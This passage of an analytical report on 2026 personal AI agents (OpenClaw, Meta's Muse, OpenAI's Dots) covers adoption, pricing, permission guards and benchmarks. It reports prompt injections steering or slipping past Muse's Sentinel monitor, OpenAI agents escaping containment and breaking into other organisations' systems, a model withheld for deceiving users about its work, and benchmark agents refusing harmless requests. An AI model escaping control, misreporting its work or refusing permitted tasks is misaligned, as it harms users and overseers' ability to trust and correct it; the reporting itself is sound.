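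By that test, he removed the obstacle too early, though not recklessly. The auditors found no critical problems, but version 2.0 stores passwords and keys unencrypted, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a machine-generated summary of an article in The Register. A newcomer can now start without reading anything, but still has to find the sandbox on their own.

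Leaving the sandbox off lets an agent do more errands, because a sandbox confines it to part of the computer. The expert who spoke to Fortune said the fundamental tension in such systems is that more access makes them both more interesting and more dangerous. Experienced users may prefer the access, but they could also most easily turn a sandbox off, so the project could have switched it on by default for everyone else.

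## Meta's Muse

Muse is a personal agent that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released in the United States on 8 September 2026. It is the strongest evidence for Steinberger's forecast because it is free, works on an ordinary phone and had millions of users within weeks. In the headline of *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta calls it "The World's First Personal AI Agent Built for Everyone". OpenClaw had called itself a personal AI assistant since December 2025, so Meta's claim to be first depends on the words "for Everyone".

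### The agent and its guard

People write to Muse in its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp. According to SecurityWeek, they can ask for something small, such as sending an email or booking travel, or something that takes months, such as a year-long exercise plan. Muse plans the task and carries it out, opening a browser, filling in forms and negotiating for its user if necessary. Gear Live (2026) lists Meta's own examples, which include turning saved Instagram recipe videos into a shopping list and organising a dinner while keeping track of who can't eat what.

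Each user's agent has its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, which also holds the user's data and the credentials for any connected accounts. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that Muse browses the web from there and that the user can watch. Users don't have to leave a computer running at home. Muse always runs in isolation, whereas OpenClaw's users have to turn the sandbox on themselves.

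A separate program called Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine as Muse. When Muse tries to take an action that involves the internet or a connected account, Sentinel looks for a policy from the user or Meta that covers it. Sentinel then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user, according to Axios. Users can give Muse read-only access to a service, and they can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time.

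OpenClaw deleted many of Summer Yue's emails after losing an instruction that existed only in the conversation. This design addresses that problem because Sentinel keeps permissions outside the conversation. If Muse lost an instruction to wait, it would still be unable to delete anything unless the user had already given it permission to delete.

Sentinel's approval requests go to the user without passing through Muse's language model, so a prompt injection that manipulates the model cannot change their wording. However, Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that injections occasionally got past the safeguards in tests before the launch.

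### Buying a suitcase

Suppose a traveller asks Muse over WhatsApp to buy a cabin suitcase that costs less than $200 and meets the airline's size limit. Based on Meta's descriptions, the purchase would go roughly as follows.

Muse first needs the airline's name, which is in the confirmation email. If the traveller has given it read access to the inbox, Muse can find the email but not reply to it. It then opens its browser, looks up the size limit and compares suitcases in several shops. All this traffic leaves the virtual machine, so Sentinel has to check it. A traveller who had to approve every page would soon give up, so a general policy presumably covers ordinary browsing.

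After choosing a suitcase, Muse puts it in the shop's basket and fills in the delivery address. Paying is a sensitive action, so Sentinel sends the traveller an approval request. The traveller can limit the approval to this transaction. The request is also the last chance to check the price, seller and measurements.

Muse then pays without access to the card number. According to Mathrubhumi, it uses a surrogate token in place of the real payment details, which stay in an encrypted vault. A malicious web page therefore could not get the number even if it made Muse reveal all the data it had. Muse also makes purchases through Plaid, a company that connects payment apps to bank accounts, according to *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on Meta's October investor call.

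These measures protect the traveller's money much better than they protect the choice of suitcase. Sentinel can check whether Muse is allowed to buy a suitcase, but not whether the suitcase is any good. A prompt injection on a shop's website could steer Muse towards the shop's own brand, and the purchase would look normal. The traveller could still notice at the approval stage, but only by comparing suitcases, which Muse was supposed to do for them.

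### Prices and revenue

Muse has a free version and two subscriptions, at $20 and $100 a month. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the vast majority of users should be able to do what they need for free. Free access is a big change from 2025, when only paying customers could use ChatGPT agent. It also distinguishes Muse from OpenClaw, whose users usually have to pay for a model.

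Muse has no advertising. Сизов reports that Meta plans to take a percentage of purchases made through Muse and to charge heavy users for its most advanced models or for more tokens. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to earn more per user than the company's existing apps, according to Bell (2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). Zuckerberg said those apps currently earn a few hundred dollars per user a year.

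If Meta kept 5% of every sale, earning $300 a year from each user would be an ambitious target. The average user would have to spend $6,000 a year through Muse, equivalent to thirty purchases of $200. Subscriptions would help less than their prices suggest. The cheaper one costs $240 a year, but if one user in twenty bought it, it would bring in an average of $12 per user.

Taking a share of sales also gives Meta a reason to want people to buy more, and to buy from shops that pay it. John Battelle's objection to the big technology companies' business models, which explained little about 2025, may fit Muse better. But Meta would lose money if users stopped trusting Muse's recommendations and left.

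For now, Meta is probably subsidising most users. Zuckerberg told investors that Muse would need a lot of computing power in the near term and would become profitable once it had grown. He expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient, and Meta is building enough capacity to serve over a billion people within a few years. The uptake so far therefore shows demand for a free personal agent, but is little evidence of how many people would pay what it costs to run.

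### How many people used Muse

The figures for Muse come from Meta and from Sensor Tower, an outside research firm that estimates app use. *Meta’s Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch* (Sunil, 2026) describes a slow start, while *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports much faster growth three weeks later. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* uses Meta's internal data, and EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's estimates. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports the number of accounts.

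| Date in 2026 | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September | 83,000 | Downloads on US iPhones | Sunil |
| 1 October | Over 5 million | Downloads | Hutchinson |
| About 1 October | Over 4 million | People who used Muse in any way in a week | The Information |
| About 1 October | Over 3 million | People who gave Muse at least one prompt in a week | The Information |
| 16 October | 2.5 million | People who used Muse that day | EconoTimes |
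| By 21 October | 10.2 million | US downloads (10.9 million worldwide) | EconoTimes |
| By 22 October | Over 10 million | People in the US and Canada who had set up an account | CNA |

The number of people who gave Muse a prompt is the most useful figure for the forecast's first test, because those people asked the agent for something. The other million or so weekly users presumably opened the app without making a request, or read something Muse had sent them unasked.

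The daily figure is fairly trustworthy because two sources agree on it. According to Сизов, Zuckerberg said that about 25% of the people who had created a Muse were using it every day. A quarter of ten million is 2.5 million, the same as Sensor Tower's estimate. Meta has an interest in a high number, but Sensor Tower is independent of Meta. Sensor Tower may even have missed some users, if it counted only the app and not WhatsApp or the web.

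ChatGPT agent also had millions of weekly users at first, then lost most of them. The latest figures for Muse come from its seventh week. ChatGPT agent may still have looked like a success at that age, so Muse's totals alone are not enough to rule out a similar collapse.

### What the advertising bought

Meta advertised Muse heavily. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse accounted for 23% of Meta's spending on advertising its own products in September and 39% in the first part of October. Muse ranked 73rd among brands in the United States by how often its advertisements appeared in September, and had risen to 21st by October. EconoTimes notes that the percentages do not show how many dollars Meta spent.

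The timing suggests that the advertising mattered a lot. In the first few days, when Muse was in the news but Meta had barely begun its campaign, 83,000 Americans downloaded it to an iPhone. That made it the second most popular app in Apple's App Store, but it was a tiny number for a company with Meta's reach. Nearly all of the ten million downloads came later. The early figure leaves out Android phones, but they are unlikely to explain much of the difference.

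Muse passed ten million US downloads within 40 days. Only 11 other apps had done so, most of them games. The most recent was Threads, in July 2023. Meta also owns Threads, so Muse's downloads may reflect Meta's skill at promoting apps as much as public interest in agents.

In Tokyo, Steinberger said demand was already ramping up, and people did seek out OpenClaw without an advertising campaign. Muse's early downloads suggest that few ordinary Americans were waiting for a personal agent, although millions were willing to try one when an advertisement offered it for free. This is still demand, since most people learn about most products through advertising, but it differs somewhat from what Steinberger described. Downloads are therefore a poor measure of how much people wanted an agent.

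Retention is better evidence because an advertisement can get someone to install an app but has much less influence on whether they still use it two weeks later.

| Time after installation | Muse users who returned | Average for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 30% | 19% |
| 14 days | 23% | 16% |

These are Sensor Tower's estimates for the United States, and they are good results for Muse, especially since people who install an app after seeing an advertisement are often less interested in it than people who went looking for it. Someone who uses an agent only to book a holiday twice a year could also be satisfied and still be counted as a lost user.

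The comparison is less favourable to Muse for two other reasons. ChatGPT came out in 2022, so its keenest users installed it long ago and people installing it in 2026 may care less about it, whereas Muse's first users include the people most eager for an agent. Muse also sends messages unprompted, so some people may have come back only because of a notification.

Muse's retention also fell faster in the second week, dropping by nearly a quarter between day 7 and day 14, while the chatbots' average fell by about a sixth. If both kept falling at those rates, Muse's lead would disappear about six weeks after installation. The rates probably won't hold exactly, since the people who remain after the first weeks tend to be the most loyal, but two weeks is too short to show that an agent has become a habit.

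Muse had 2.5 million daily users on 16 October, 15% (about 330,000) more than a week earlier. People were downloading it about two million times a week, judging by the totals in early and late October, so Meta was gaining roughly one daily user for every six downloads. At that rate, daily use could stop growing soon after Meta cut back its advertising, unless more of the new users stayed.

Even so, Muse did better on the second test than QClaw or ChatGPT agent. OpenClaw has no retention figures. Muse probably also passes the third test, that users are not mainly technical. The figures don't break down its users by occupation, but setting it up requires no technical skill, and its ten million users in the United States and Canada are unlikely to be mostly programmers.

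### What people delegated

Shopping was one of the most popular uses. PostToday (2026), a Thai news site, reports from the same investor call that more than one in four users shopped with Muse and that the average order was $200. Сизов applies the fraction only to "engaged" users, a smaller group than everyone with an account. If "engaged" users are the roughly four million who used Muse in a week, about a million people had shopped with it.

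Zuckerberg said Muse's average order of $200 had surprised even industry experts. The figure may not mean that people generally trusted Muse with serious purchases, because a few large orders can raise an average a lot. For example, nine orders of $50 and one holiday for $1,550 average $200. The median, the size of the middle order, would be a better guide to what a typical user was willing to let Muse buy.

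People also connected Muse to their email and calendars. Zuckerberg took this as a sign that they trusted its security. Some surely did, but others may have pressed "allow" without thinking, as people do with most apps. He also said that Plaid's connector was more active on Muse than it had ever been on any other service. This is stronger evidence of trust, because linking a bank account takes more effort and makes the risk more obvious.

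These numbers are of little use for the fourth test, whether the agent finishes its tasks. A completed order shows that Muse got through the checkout, but not that it bought the right thing at a fair price, or that the customer kept it. Zuckerberg told investors that Muse had achieved "product-market fit", meaning that it gave a large group of people something they wanted. The retention figures partly support this, but people can keep using a free product that makes mistakes if the mistakes do little harm.

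### A buyer comes to the door

A case in Toronto shows how Muse can cause trouble while staying within its permissions. Matt Robb was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and allowed Muse to answer messages there without asking each time. Muse arranged for a buyer to collect the keyboard. According to EconoTimes, Robb had thought Muse would check again before sending anyone to the building. David Singleton of Meta's Superintelligence Labs said the company reviewed the case and found no breach of Muse's privacy controls.

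Both of them may well be right. Robb had given permission to answer messages, and Muse did nothing else. But the risk of a message depends on its content. Replying "Yes, it's still available" is harmless, but arranging for a stranger to visit is not. A system that checks only the type of action will treat both messages alike. To tell them apart, Sentinel would have to judge what each message commits the user to, which is much harder.

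Meta could make Muse ask more often, but its executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving requests reflexively, which can undermine safety. Meta therefore designed Muse to ask about sensitive actions and to carry on with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised. This approach seems right, and the mistake in Robb's case was probably to class all Marketplace replies as low-risk. An approval request before any message that gives out an address or arranges a meeting would have interrupted Robb only once.

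### Privacy

A personal agent that works well has more information about its user than a social network does. SiliconANGLE reports that Muse can connect to financial, health and smart home apps as well as email and calendars. Meta makes most of its money by using personal data to target advertising, so many people have reason to hesitate before giving it this information.

Meta says each virtual machine is private to its user. But the machines run on Meta's computers, and staff can technically look at users' Muse data, although company policy forbids it. Meta can also use what people ask its models unless they opt out. Most people never change a default setting, so the option mainly protects those who were already worried about privacy.

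A later version, Muse Confidential VM, is supposed to prevent even Meta from seeing what happens inside the virtual machine. In September Meta aimed to release it before the end of the year, and in late October Zuckerberg was still describing it as a future product. If it works as promised, it will answer the strongest part of the privacy objection. Until then, people choosing between Muse and OpenClaw have to decide whether it is riskier to trust Meta with their data or to keep it and secure it themselves. Muse offers much better protection than OpenClaw against strangers and careless mistakes.

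### Amazon shuts Muse out

Less than two weeks after the launch, Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its website. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant entirely. Meta refused. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon then received an automatic message objecting to unauthorised access, according to *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent* (Kitson, 2026).

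Amazon gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons. These are legitimate concerns about a program that can spend a customer's money and may obey instructions hidden in a product page. But Amazon also has a commercial motive. It earns money by deciding which products shoppers see first, and it has its own shopping assistant. If Muse chose the products, Amazon would only fill the orders, and Meta might want a percentage of each sale. Bishop describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) adds that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

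The dispute directly tests Steinberger's view that blocking only slows agents down. That view is more plausible for OpenClaw, which can browse from its owner's computer and home internet connection. Muse browses from Meta's cloud, which probably makes it much easier to recognise. Meta is also a large company that has to deal with Amazon, and it could not disguise millions of shoppers without risking a lawsuit.

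People kept shopping with Muse after it lost access to Amazon, as the figures Zuckerberg gave investors a month after the block show. But the block does make Muse less useful. A traveller who wants the cheapest suitcase may have to check Amazon by hand, and could then just as easily buy it there.

Other companies may act against the customer instead of the agent. Resy, a restaurant reservation service, has made clear it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, Axios reported. Someone who asks Muse to find a table could lose their Resy account.

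## OpenAI's Dots and the claim that large companies could not have built OpenClaw

Dots are personal agents inside ChatGPT. OpenAI announced them on 29 September 2026, three weeks after Meta released Muse and about seven months after Steinberger joined OpenAI. Steinberger had also told AFP in Tokyo that OpenClaw "couldn't have come from those big companies". Dots and Muse are the best available test of that claim because both are broad personal agents from very large companies.

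### How a Dot works

Each user gets one Dot, with a name and a cartoon face. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, has its own computer and browser in the cloud, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. The user gives it a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*). At first a Dot can use only its own computer. It asks for access to other tools when a task needs them, and for approval before sensitive actions.

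ChatGPT agent also had its own computer and requested permission before "actions of consequence", as MacRumors (2025) reported. The main difference is that a Dot can start work by itself. When its user isn't working with it, it reads their connected apps and looks for ways to help. Isa Fulford, who worked on ChatGPT agent, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that users had to initiate all of its tasks, but that agents should eventually act without being asked.

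OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops $300 in price a few weeks after the user buys it. The Dot notices the sale, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes a similar case from OpenAI's launch post. An early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication, and his Dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it after he agreed.

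OpenAI restricts this unprompted research to read-only tools, according to *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026). A Dot looking through an inbox unprompted therefore can't delete messages the way Summer Yue's OpenClaw did. The restriction protects less well against prompt injection, because a malicious email can still influence what the Dot suggests, and the user may approve the suggestion.

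Steinberger probably worked on Dots, since OpenAI hired him to lead its next generation of personal agents, Tech Brew reported. But neither he nor OpenAI seems to have said what he contributed. He is known to lead Claw Labs, which works on improvements that OpenAI shares with OpenClaw. Fulford's interview shows that OpenAI wanted agents of this kind before it hired him.

### Who could get one

Dots launched for subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro and Business Premium plans in some countries, with a test version for large organisations. Pro cost at least $100 a month. Fried wrote that OpenAI was targeting high-end subscribers, mostly developers, at least at first.

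That day Altman told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday", according to *OpenAI connects the Dots* (Newton, 2026). Steinberger had said "this year", but with three months of the year left, his own employer was still treating such a product as a future project. In 2026 the forecast therefore depended mostly on other companies, above all Meta. OpenAI's timing doesn't refute the forecast, because Steinberger never said that ordinary people would get their agents from OpenAI.

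OpenAI moved faster than "someday" suggested. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that OpenAI tried Dots with some subscribers to its $20 Plus plan in November and began offering them to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. It also extended them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. OpenAI's examples for that release included the television refund, a rise in an internet bill, a search for a flat and a clash of shifts at a volunteer event, and were more domestic than the meetings and software bugs in CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

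Most ChatGPT users still couldn't have a Dot. The Free and Go plans don't include one, according to Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026), and Plus subscribers were getting theirs gradually. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users paid in 2025, so if that share has roughly held, about 19 in 20 had no access in early December. oaoage's *dots* (2026), a Japanese news page, reports that only Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States can let a Dot pay through ChatGPT Wallet, and only some Pro users can text it from their phone's messaging app.

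OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any figure for how many people use Dots. Before December, almost all users were on expensive plans or in workplaces, and a few days of wider availability is too short to show whether Plus subscribers will keep using them. The current terms would also inflate any early count, because OpenAI has temporarily raised the usage limits and large organisations pay nothing extra until 14 January 2027.

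### What reviewers got their Dots to do

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, had only a couple of hours with a Dot before publishing. In that time it:

- turned down a radio appearance that clashed with another commitment
- drafted an email to a lawyer about a new company's holiday policy
- answered questions from a bookkeeper
- helped fill in an insurance broker's form about an office building
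- drafted a meeting agenda and notes for a panel discussion.

The insurance form was the hardest of these. The broker wanted details that Newton didn't know, such as whether the building had fire sprinklers. The Dot found the lease, searched city websites, checked budget documents and asked Newton follow-up questions. It could then answer all but two of the broker's questions.

Newton, whose fiancé works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, was more impressed with Dots than with the other agents. The results were good, but almost all these errands ended in a document or a message that Newton could check for mistakes. None involved buying or booking anything.

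Dan Shipper of the technology publication Every used a Dot for a few days before the launch. While Shipper was rescheduling a flight, the Dot warned that the new time would clash with an unread meeting request in Slack. This is a good argument for giving one agent access to several accounts, since neither the airline nor Slack had the information needed to detect the clash.

But *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) found the Dot too buggy to recommend. It had frequent problems with permissions, dropped messages, and often failed to connect to the browser inside ChatGPT. Shipper and the Dot both got confused about whether it should work on its own computer, in that browser or in a separate chat. Even so, Shipper had started using it rather than opening new Codex conversations, and expected OpenAI to fix many of the problems within a week or two.

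Voorhees, in *OpenAI's Dots*, was happier with the permission requests, which felt natural and came at a comfortable pace. Voorhees may have had a better version or given it different work. The review's complaints are that a user can have only one Dot, that its single long conversation isn't searchable, and that it can connect to only one Mac at a time.

The first European users could try Dots in December. Hoeijmakers (2026), who had already used AI with access to email, documents and a calendar, writes in *ChatGPT Dots* of reading OpenAI's announcement several times and struggling to find anything new. After a few days, Hoeijmakers saw the attraction of giving an agent a continuing responsibility, such as keeping track of emails that still need an answer. OpenAI had combined existing abilities so that users didn't have to, which matters much more to people who would never have done so themselves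 than to people who already had.

All four reviewers write about technology or use it heavily at work, so they don't represent users like Steinberger's mother well. OpenAI may not have decided whom it was building Dots for. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy*, found that Dots seemed split between work and personal life.

### Large companies before and after OpenClaw

Steinberger told Forster that large companies "would have worried too much about what could go wrong", while he had just wanted to show people the future. He added that the next innovation in AI could come from "someone who just wants to have fun".

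Steinberger can't have meant that large companies lacked the ability to build OpenClaw, because Anthropic had already built the difficult part. Leonis Newsletter's *OpenClaw (aka Clawdbot) and the AI Threshold Effect* identifies the existing tool he connected to WhatsApp as Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenClaw's contribution, according to UNU, was to bring agents out of the programmer's terminal and into a messaging app. Plenty of engineers at Anthropic could have done that, so the question is whether the company would have released the result.

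Large companies were willing to release agents. OpenAI had put out Operator and ChatGPT agent in 2025, and Anthropic had an agent for the Chrome browser. These had much narrower access than OpenClaw. Operator, for instance, refused banking transactions. Even so, ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI warned of inherent risks in letting AI take actions and use personal data.

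Cowork, the general agent that Anthropic released in January 2026, is the most informative comparison. It came out within two months of OpenClaw's first version, and many OpenClaw users ran OpenClaw on Anthropic's models, so the two products often relied on similar models. Leonis Newsletter describes OpenClaw as more powerful but less constrained, which is what one would expect if Steinberger was right about caution.

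The Information wrote that OpenClaw's popularity in late January "lit a fire" under companies developing personal agents. By the spring, Meta had bought Moltbook and hired the team behind an agent start-up, while Anthropic had enabled users to control Claude remotely from a phone. Google instead moved the team behind Project Mariner from browser automation to coding agents. The agents for teams that OpenAI released on 22 April were also cautious products, working within permissions set by the employer, according to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026).

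Muse arrived nine and a half months after Steinberger saved OpenClaw's first code, and Dots just over ten months after. Both can act on their own, keep running when the user's computer is off, and access email, calendars and money, but neither has OpenClaw's default settings.

| | OpenClaw | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | A computer the user owns or rents | A virtual machine in Meta's cloud | A cloud computer supplied by OpenAI |
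| What it may touch | By default, anything on that computer, plus connected accounts | Connected accounts, within the limits set for each | Connected apps, and the user's Mac if the user allows it |
| When it must ask | When the user has set up approval requests | Before sensitive actions, such as payments | Before sensitive actions, including every purchase |
| Who pays | The user, usually by buying access to a model | Mostly Meta for now, plus some subscribers | Subscribers, from $20 a month ($100 at launch) |

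OpenClaw's users have to add most of the restrictions themselves, while Muse and Dots come with them built in and let users relax some. No large company seems to have released an agent as unrestricted as OpenClaw, even after seeing how popular it was. Microsoft came closest by using OpenClaw's technology in its own agent, Scout, but by then outsiders had taken the initial risk. Apple controls the iPhone and could give an assistant deep access to it, but in Fried's judgement its new version of Siri had not really reached the agent stage.

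The claim seems right that no large company would have published OpenClaw as it was in November 2025. But it seems wrong if it means that large companies worry too much to make a broad personal agent at all, since they did so after about ten months. They may have needed OpenClaw to see that people wanted one. Even their later products may owe something to outsiders, because OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator and Meta hired a start-up's team.

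The success of Instinct, a personal agent that people use through messages, adds little to the case. Newton wrote in September that Silicon Valley had recently become captivated by it. Instinct comes from a start-up, which suggests that a company doesn't need Meta's size to compete. But it became popular months after OpenClaw did, so its success is not evidence that start-ups would have built such an agent first.

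### Whether worry was the reason

Large companies may have been slow because the models weren't good enough, rather than because they were worried. Leonis Newsletter says that in mid-2025 models were too brittle, expensive and unreliable to run continuously without supervision, and that the breakthrough was Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month that Steinberger began OpenClaw. This explains well why nobody had a working product earlier, but it explains much less about the following months, when Anthropic had the same model as Steinberger and built something more restricted with it.

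Part of that later delay was probably ordinary development time. A programmer can publish an hour's work and let users fix it, but a company with hundreds of millions of customers has to build billing, customer support and a setup that works on every phone. Meta had been planning Muse for a long time before it appeared.

Cost better explains why agents have been slow to reach ordinary people. Even at two cents per wake-up, an agent that wakes every half hour costs about $29 a month, more than a Plus subscriber pays. Providing one to each of a billion free users would cost about $29 billion a month. Voorhees left OpenAI's event with the impression that the limit of one Dot per user had more to do with server capacity than with principle.

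OpenClaw avoids this problem because its users pay for their own models. A large company could have done the same by publishing free software and charging for the model as usual, and it would have sold more tokens. So cost can explain Altman's "someday", but not why no large company built something like OpenClaw.

Legal liability is harder to separate from Steinberger's explanation, since a lawsuit is one of the things that can go wrong. A company that runs agents on its own computers, under its own name, is an easier target for a lawsuit than a programmer who gives away code for people to run at home. It could also lose business customers. An expert quoted by IBM thought workplaces were unlikely to adopt OpenClaw soon because it exposed employers to too many vulnerabilities.

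OpenAI's release dates in Europe are consistent with legal caution. ChatGPT agent was available in the UK from the start but reached the European Economic Area and Switzerland late, and OpenAI gave no reason at the time, ITPro noted. Dots took about nine weeks to reach all three, while Europeans could download OpenClaw the day it appeared. Regulation seems the most likely reason for the delays, but this is an inference from the dates.

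Worry was therefore probably a large part of the reason, but it is much less clear that the companies worried "too much". OpenAI had reason to worry. *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid* (Wright, 2026) describes months of reports that the company's agents had escaped containment and broken into other organisations' systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, OpenAI announced Dots less than a day after it held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Newton reports that the model had regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done, which would be a serious fault in an agent that works while its user is away.

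OpenAI gave Dots the older GPT-6 Astra instead, which it considered much better aligned. OpenAI changed the product because it was worried, but still released it. OpenClaw's exposed Gateways and Yue's deleted emails also give some support to the companies' caution, since they were the kind of trouble the companies would have worried about. Because Steinberger was willing to publish anyway, enthusiasts got personal agents months earlier. The slower companies probably made the better product for people who would never configure a sandbox.

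## How well agents did everyday tasks in 2026

In the second half of 2026, the best agents finished between 50% and about 70% of the everyday tasks that researchers gave them. This was clearly better than in the spring, but well below what most people would accept from an assistant booking their flight.

The evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) had agents buy, book and apply for things on real websites. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, September 2026) sent agents on errands in a simulated world. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) set tasks such as choosing a product or planning a trip. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) covers spreadsheets, documents and slides.

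| Month in 2026 | Tasks | Best score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 153 purchases, bookings and forms on 144 live websites | 33% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Zhang and colleagues |
| September | 104 errands with simulated businesses, three runs each | 71% (Fo) | Olieslagers and colleagues |
| November | 77 research, comparison, planning and drafting tasks | 55% (Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1) | Huang and colleagues |
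| December | 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint | 98% (several models) | Artificial Analysis |

The tasks differ too much for these rows to show a trend.

### Buying and booking on real websites

Zhang and colleagues asked people which websites they regularly used and what they did there. A person then completed each of 153 tasks while software recorded the session. Eight language models, all running in OpenClaw, attempted each task once. A browser extension stopped the final click from reaching the website, so no orders were placed. Another model graded each attempt as a pass or fail by comparing it with the person's.

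Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the results and also got the best score. Human reviewers gave it 35%, slightly more than it gave itself, so bias towards its own work doesn't explain the result. GPT-5.4 completed only 6.5% of the tasks. No model scored above 31% on the travel tasks.

People completed every task, which shows that the tasks were possible. This isn't a fair measure of human performance, though, because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that needed a code sent to a phone or a check of identity papers.

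Many of the failures had little to do with intelligence. Websites blocked the agents as bots, and some agents refused harmless requests or stopped just before the last step. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that failures on live websites include both tasks the agent couldn't do and tasks the site didn't allow. Both leave the user's task unfinished, but better models fix only the first kind.

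### The autumn results

Wajo ran the September test and sells Fo, the assistant that won it, so the results for products it doesn't sell are more useful. OpenClaw, with its default settings, completed 42% of the errands. Claude Opus 5.5, given a one-sentence instruction and Wajo's tools, completed 64%. Wajo had some reason to make both look bad, though it gave OpenClaw the same access to accounts and websites as Fo.

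The errands included realistic setbacks, such as a discount code that appeared only on the basket page, a seller who never replied, or a first appointment that was already taken. After each run, software checked the simulated businesses' records, so an agent couldn't pass just by claiming that it had made a booking.

The gap between OpenClaw and Opus shows that the model alone is a poor guide to how well a personal agent will work, because much depends on the software around it. Some of OpenClaw's failures came from missing tools, such as a list for tracking unfinished tasks. Huang and colleagues found a similar effect when they ran one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in four programs. It passed 32% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex but only 13% in Qwen Code.

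The tasks in the November test had no fixed answers. One, for example, asked for a bag under $75 suitable for a full day's backpacking. So Huang and colleagues wrote down in advance the conditions any good answer had to meet, an average of 7.6 per task. They ran 23 combinations of program and model on all 77 tasks, for a total of 1,771 runs. A judge model checked the agents' claims against the web pages they cited and scored each part of the work from 1 to 5. To pass, an agent needed at least 85% overall and at least 3 on every part.

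The two best models passed 42 of the 77 tasks. The best score was 67% on planning but only 48% on comparing and choosing, which is most of what shopping involves. Huang and colleagues had people check the judge's scoring but don't report how well people do the tasks themselves, though a person in a hurry would probably fail some.

This test also gives the best evidence of change since the spring. GPT-5.5, which was out by May, passed 22% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each passed 49% in the same program at the same effort setting. The newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, may do better still. Neither autumn test included them, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the improvements.

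The work was often better than a 55% pass rate suggests. Among four of the strongest combinations, 72% of the imperfect parts scored 4 out of 5. But some omissions would have been expensive. One user wanted to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, and rent it to holidaymakers. GPT-6 Sol studied the market and mentioned that the property had to be legally eligible, but didn't check whether local rules allowed short-term rentals.

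None of these results covers agents that look for tasks on their own, as OpenAI's Dots do. *Claw-Anything*, a benchmark from May 2026, found that agents did worse as they got access to more of a user's digital life, and that tasks requiring initiative were especially hard. This is a problem for personal agents, which need that access to be useful, although models have improved since then.

### Clicking is no longer the main problem

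In 2025, ChatGPT agent could get stuck on a drop-down menu. By December 2026, the best models could edit a spreadsheet using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Artificial Analysis found that several of them lost no points to browser actions. Their few errors came mostly from misreading values on the screen.

On OSWorld, which tests agents on whole computers, the model behind Operator had scored about half as well as people. But *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that reported scores for several newer models are above the human score on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that tasks in the successor to OSWorld take agents more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model a score of 72.6% on the successor, with credit for partly finished tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored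 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes per task.

An agent that fails at an errand in late 2026 is more likely to have missed something the user needed or trusted a detail it hadn't checked than to have failed to find the right button. In other cases, the website may have blocked it.

### Why a high score can still disappoint

Errors compound over long tasks, as they did for the coding agents of 2025. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete a 20-step flight check-in about 67% of the time (0.98^20), if its mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them.

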